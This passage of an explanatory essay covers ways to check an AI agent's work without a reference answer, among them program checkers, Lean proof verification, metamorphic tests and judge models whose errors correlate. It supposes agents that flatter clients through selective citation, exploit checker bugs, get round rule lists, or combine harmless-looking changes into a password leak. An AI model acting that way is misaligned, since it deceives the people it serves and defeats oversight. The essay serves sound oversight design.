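| The agent's actions | The log shows only permitted sites and tools, and spending below a limit | Whether the permitted actions were sensible |
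| Recommendation | The report contains one | Whether it is good |

If the report mentions a 20% fall in injuries in another town, from 50 a year to 40, a program can look up both numbers and recalculate the percentage. But it can't detect that the 50 came from an unusually bad year, after which injuries would probably have fallen anyway.

The council commissioned the report mainly for the contents of the last column. An agent trained on its readers' approval could pass every check in the middle column while citing only studies that support what the council's leader has already said publicly.

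### Checking an answer without producing it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built a theory of program checking on this in the late 1980s. UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a set of course notes, gives a definition. Write f(x) for the correct answer on input x and P(x) for the program's answer. A checker C is a second program that may call P as often as it likes, and it must meet two conditions:

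if P is correct on every input, C accepts P(x)

if P(x) ≠ f(x), C rejects P(x) with very high probability

Neither condition covers a program that is right on x but wrong on other inputs, so C may accept or reject its answer. Acceptance is therefore evidence about one output, not the whole program, as Mori and Itoh note in their account of Blum and Kannan's idea.

The course notes use matrix multiplication as an example. Fast methods for it are complicated, so programmers are likely to make mistakes. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices A and B and returns S:

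A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], S = [19 22; 43 51]

The semicolons separate rows. The last entry of S should be 50. The checker picks a random vector r, for instance (2, 3), and computes Sr and A(Br), which are equal if S is the true product. Here Br is (28, 38), so A(Br) is (104, 236). But Sr is (104, 239), so the checker rejects S without computing the product.

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product the ordinary way. If each entry of r can take k equally likely values and the arithmetic is exact, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/k. If k is 1,000, two independent checks reduce that bound to one in a million.

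The same check works if the program P is a neural network. Engineers don't need to know the rate of coincident failure, because the probability of missing an error depends on the random choice of r, not on an assumption about how P fails. They do need to make sure the checker's few lines of code are correct.

The checker must also test everything that matters. Sha's sorting checker needed to test only the order because engineers did not let the fast program change the items. Without that restriction, as UC Davis' *Lecture 11* points out, the checker must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The quotation check on the council's report is similarly incomplete, because a report without quotations passes it.

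### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A conventional program can check some mathematical proofs that no conventional program could have found, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in Lean, a language in which a program called the kernel checks every step. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

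Verifying the proof meant establishing four things: that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and not a similar one, and that every step is valid. Programs did nearly all the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the export, which contains no code that could interfere with them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers, written in Rust, took less than half an hour.

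Using several checkers is N-version programming again. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend it in the hope that a bug in one checker will not be in another. That hope was weakened in 2026, when AI models helped people find a cluster of bugs in the Lean kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked.

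Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. A checker proven correct in this way is a better safeguard than another ordinary checker, because it doesn't depend on different programmers making different mistakes.

None of these programs can check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to confirm that. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement the year before, when the proof did not yet exist, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Experts in number theory and in Lean had also examined it.

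A wrong statement can be hard to spot. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would discover that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the statement had excluded zero but required n to be a multiple of 4, a proof would pass every check but establish only a case that Fermat himself proved in the 17th century.

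Xena reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the theorems it published in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but someone who read only that the papers "came with Lean code" could easily have believed it.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. In an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

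The checkers work for mathematics because people can write down exactly what they want proved. The town council can't do that, because "The lower limit would be good for the town" has no formal version that all the councillors would accept.

### Comparing answers to related questions

When nobody knows the right answer, people may still know how the answer should change if the question changes. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998, uses this. A tester chooses a relation between two inputs and the relation that should then hold between the two outputs:

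if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) holds, then Rₒ(P(x₁), P(x₂)) must hold

The program fails the test if the first relation holds and the second doesn't.

For the council's report, a tester could give the agent the same 40 studies in two orders. The recommendation shouldn't depend on the order. Because the agent can produce different outputs from identical input, the tester runs it 20 times with each order. Suppose it recommends the lower limit in 18 runs when the favourable studies come first and in 8 runs when they come last. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the order is affecting the recommendation. The test doesn't show which recommendation is right, and an agent that always recommended the lower limit without reading the studies would pass it.

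One metamorphic relation can generate any number of tests without labelled answers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from the research literature and implements 36 of them. A simple one is that a paraphrased question should get the same answer. Other relations require the answer to change. For example, if "Anna employs Ben" becomes "Ben employs Anna", a model that extracts who employs whom should reverse its answer.

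They ran 549,548 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and the models violated the expected relation in 18% of them on average. The rate was 12% for question answering and 32% for extracting relations between people or things. It ranged from 0% to 80% across individual metamorphic relations. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. All three models are now old, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about current models.

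Terragni reports that the researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. If those 937 are typical, roughly 11% of all the tests exposed a real fault and 7% produced false alarms. Some false alarms occurred because the paraphrase had changed the question's meaning, and others because the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. The researchers compared outputs using a similarity score from BERT, another language model, so the comparator was partly learned.

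The choice of relation matters more than the number of tests for detecting a wrong objective. If the council suspects that the agent favours whoever commissions the work, a tester can tell the agent in half the runs that the council's leader supports the change and in the other half that the leader opposes it. A large difference in the recommendations would be strong evidence that the agent is telling its clients what they want to hear. The test would not detect a fixed preference for lower speed limits, because an agent with that preference would give the same recommendation in both halves.

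### Constraints and self-checks

A simpler safeguard is a list of things the system must never do. The council's software could block the agent from spending more than £50, opening sites outside an approved list or sending email. People can read such rules, and a conventional program can enforce them on every action.

The rules cover only what their writers foresaw. Someone who forbids email because the agent might contact residents may not think of a public forum on an approved site. The agent can post a question there that names a resident and their street. Adding a rule for forums fixes only that case.

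A 1990 experiment gives some idea of how well people foresee faults. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall describe hiring 24 graduate students to write self-checks, which are tests inside a program that raise an alarm when something looks wrong. The students wrote checks for the launch interceptor program from Knight and Leveson's earlier experiment. Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone, then added checks to a program someone else had written.

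The researchers ran the programs on 100,000 new random cases and compared the self-checks with voting among two or three versions. Both methods found the same number of faults, but not the same ones. A self-check that could detect a fault caught every error the fault caused, whereas voting caught only some of the failures. The self-checks also exposed faults that voting among 28 versions on a million cases had missed, because a self-check can examine values inside the program while a vote compares only the final outputs.

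The students' results varied greatly. Some wrote good checks but put them where they could not detect the error, and many checks raised false alarms. Checks based on the specification alone were less effective than both kinds combined. The experiment supports using self-checks alongside a second program, not in place of one.

Part of the advantage disappears with a neural network, because nobody can say in advance what most of its internal values should be. An agent's log can partly make up for this. For example, a check of the log could raise an alarm if the agent cites a study it never opened, even if the final report looks faultless.

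### Another model as the reference

A second language model can do tasks that no conventional program can, such as writing its own report on speed limits or judging whether the first model's argument holds. This gives engineers a reference to compare against on almost any task. However, people can't inspect that reference, and it was trained on much the same public text as the system it is supposed to check.

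Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They took the answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
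| The same, if models chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

A comparator can't detect these shared wrong answers. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, they would give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of questions, and the comparison would expose 93% of each model's errors. If instead they are both wrong on the same 12% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions, and the comparison exposes only 64% of each model's errors.

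Choosing a model from another company helped only slightly. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect, raising the agreement by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

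Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two perfect models will give identical answers to those questions and both be marked wrong. As models become more accurate, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors. These mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since agreement was well above chance for nearly all pairs, including weak ones.

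Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the correct ones. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong. A team that uses a strong model to approve a weaker one would therefore tend to overestimate the weaker model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues advise using known answers to correct for this bias, separately for each pair of judge and model.

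Adding more models gives less protection than their number suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Part of the shortfall must come from the weaker models, which would lower the vote's accuracy even if their mistakes were less alike.

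*Nine judges, two effective votes*, a paper that Gorbett and colleagues cite, gives its finding in its title. One standard way to count effective votes uses the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between judges is 0.44, nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, and a hundred would provide only about as much as 2.2.

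Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. Wenger and Kenett, quoted by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. For the council's report, two models could well choose the same famous studies and overlook the same obscure ones, and nobody has an answer key that would reveal this.

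The risk is greater for a wrong objective than for a wrong fact. If two companies trained their models on people's approval of the answers, both models may have learned to flatter, and each may rate the other's flattering report highly. Comparing a trained policy with a trusted base policy has the same problem if the base policy was trained similarly.

A second model is more useful when it gets a narrow question and information that the first model did not select. For example, the council could ask it whether page 12 of a study supports a particular sentence in the report. A person can check the answer in a few minutes, so the council can label a sample and measure how often the second model is wrong. A broad question, such as whether the report is good, is more likely to produce an opinion that both models share.

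### A frozen earlier model

Engineers can also use an earlier version of the same model, stored with its weights unchanged. It does the same task as the new version, needs no specification, and its behaviour can't drift. Comparing the two versions is a good way to find out that an update has changed something.

The comparison needs a baseline, because a frozen model can still give different answers to the same question. Suppose the frozen model contradicts itself on 12% of repeated questions and the new version contradicts the frozen one on 15%. Only the extra 3 points are evidence of a change. At the error rates used in the earlier drift calculation, the team needs about 780 comparisons to distinguish 15% from 12%, provided it already knows the 12% accurately.

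To compare an agent with an older version of itself, a team has to store the web pages the old version read as well as its weights. If the old version researched speed limits in March and the new one does so in September, studies published in between may account for the whole difference in their findings. A customer who rents a model over the internet may be unable to make this comparison, because the company that runs the model can withdraw the old version.

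Metamorphic tests take fewer resources. Terragni suggests running the same set whenever the model or its instructions change and checking whether the failure rate rises or falls. Faulty tests, such as paraphrases that change the meaning, stay the same between runs, so they distort this comparison less than they would distort an estimate of the true error rate.

Neither method shows that the earlier behaviour was right, and a comparison with recorded outputs does not either. If the old version chose studies to please the client, a new version that has stopped doing so will look like a regression. People therefore have to read some of the changed answers and decide which version they prefer, without assuming that the older one is correct.

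### A reference written by AI

Coding agents have made conventional programs so much less work to write that it makes sense to write one for a single report and then throw it away. An engineer can ask an agent for a program that recalculates every injury rate in the council's report from the police records. That program is a reference in the full sense, and people can inspect it like any other program.

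But the model that wrote the program may have misunderstood the task in the same way as the model being checked. Police records count both collisions and casualties, and one collision can injure four people. If the agent counted collisions where the council wanted casualties, a program written by the same model may well do so too, and the two figures will agree. Coding agents have made the same mistakes as one another even when working from a much more precise specification.

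The remedy is for someone to read the program, which is realistic for 50 lines and much less so for 5,000. Tests worked out by hand also help. For example, a made-up record with one collision and four casualties would expose the counting mistake.

In July 2026, before writing con-leche, Breitner tried a more ambitious solution for Lean by having Claude build a proof checker that had to justify each of its steps in a small, simple logical system. If Claude made a mistake in the main program, a step would usually lack a justification, so the checker would fail to accept the proof instead of accepting a false one. People would have to trust only the small system and the translation into it. After a few weeks, the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the justifications made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

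That approach works only for tasks whose correct results can be stated formally. For the rest of the council's report, a coding agent can write more checks for the middle column of the table, and perhaps better ones than a hurried engineer would. But it can't write a conventional program that decides whether the recommendation is good, for the same reason people can't.

### Splitting the task into parts

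A task that can't be checked as a whole may still contain many parts that can. Suppose the council's report makes 200 factual statements, of which 4 are false. Checking each against its source, with a program or a narrow question to a second model, might catch 90% of the false statements and leave 0.4 on average. A councillor who read the report from start to finish would probably catch fewer. Splitting the task this way also lets people spend their own time on the parts that no program covers.

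Splitting a task into small checks works best for the Riemann proof. The kernel checks one step at a time, and the rules of logic guarantee that if every step is valid, the whole proof is valid. Checking each statement in a report gives no such guarantee, because true statements can together create a false impression.

Suppose that 25 of the 40 available studies found fewer injuries after a lower limit and 15 found no effect. An agent that cites ten of the 25 and none of the 15 misleads through its selection, even though it has written nothing false and every citation passes. Someone who thinks of this problem can also check for it, since ten studies drawn at random from the 40 would all be favourable only about once in 260 times. But 200 statements form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, and nobody can list in advance all the ways that statements might mislead in combination.

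Long agent tasks have the same weakness. An agent that maintains a company's software might make a change that records passwords in a log, supposedly to investigate a fault. Three weeks later, it might make another that sends the logs to an outside service for storage. Each change passes its tests and has a reasonable purpose, but together they give that service customers' passwords. When two files broke the Linux kernel only in combination, Carlini's test program could find them because the kernel visibly failed. In this example the software keeps working, so no test fails and nobody looks for the two changes.

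Engineers can reduce the risk by also checking the combined result of all the changes. A program could plant a fake password in the system each night and search everything that leaves the company for it. This would catch the leak however many changes had caused it. The engineer who wrote the program would not need to foresee which changes those were, but would still need to have thought of passwords. For the council's report, the closest equivalent is to have someone who knows the subject read the whole report with the full list of 40 studies at hand.
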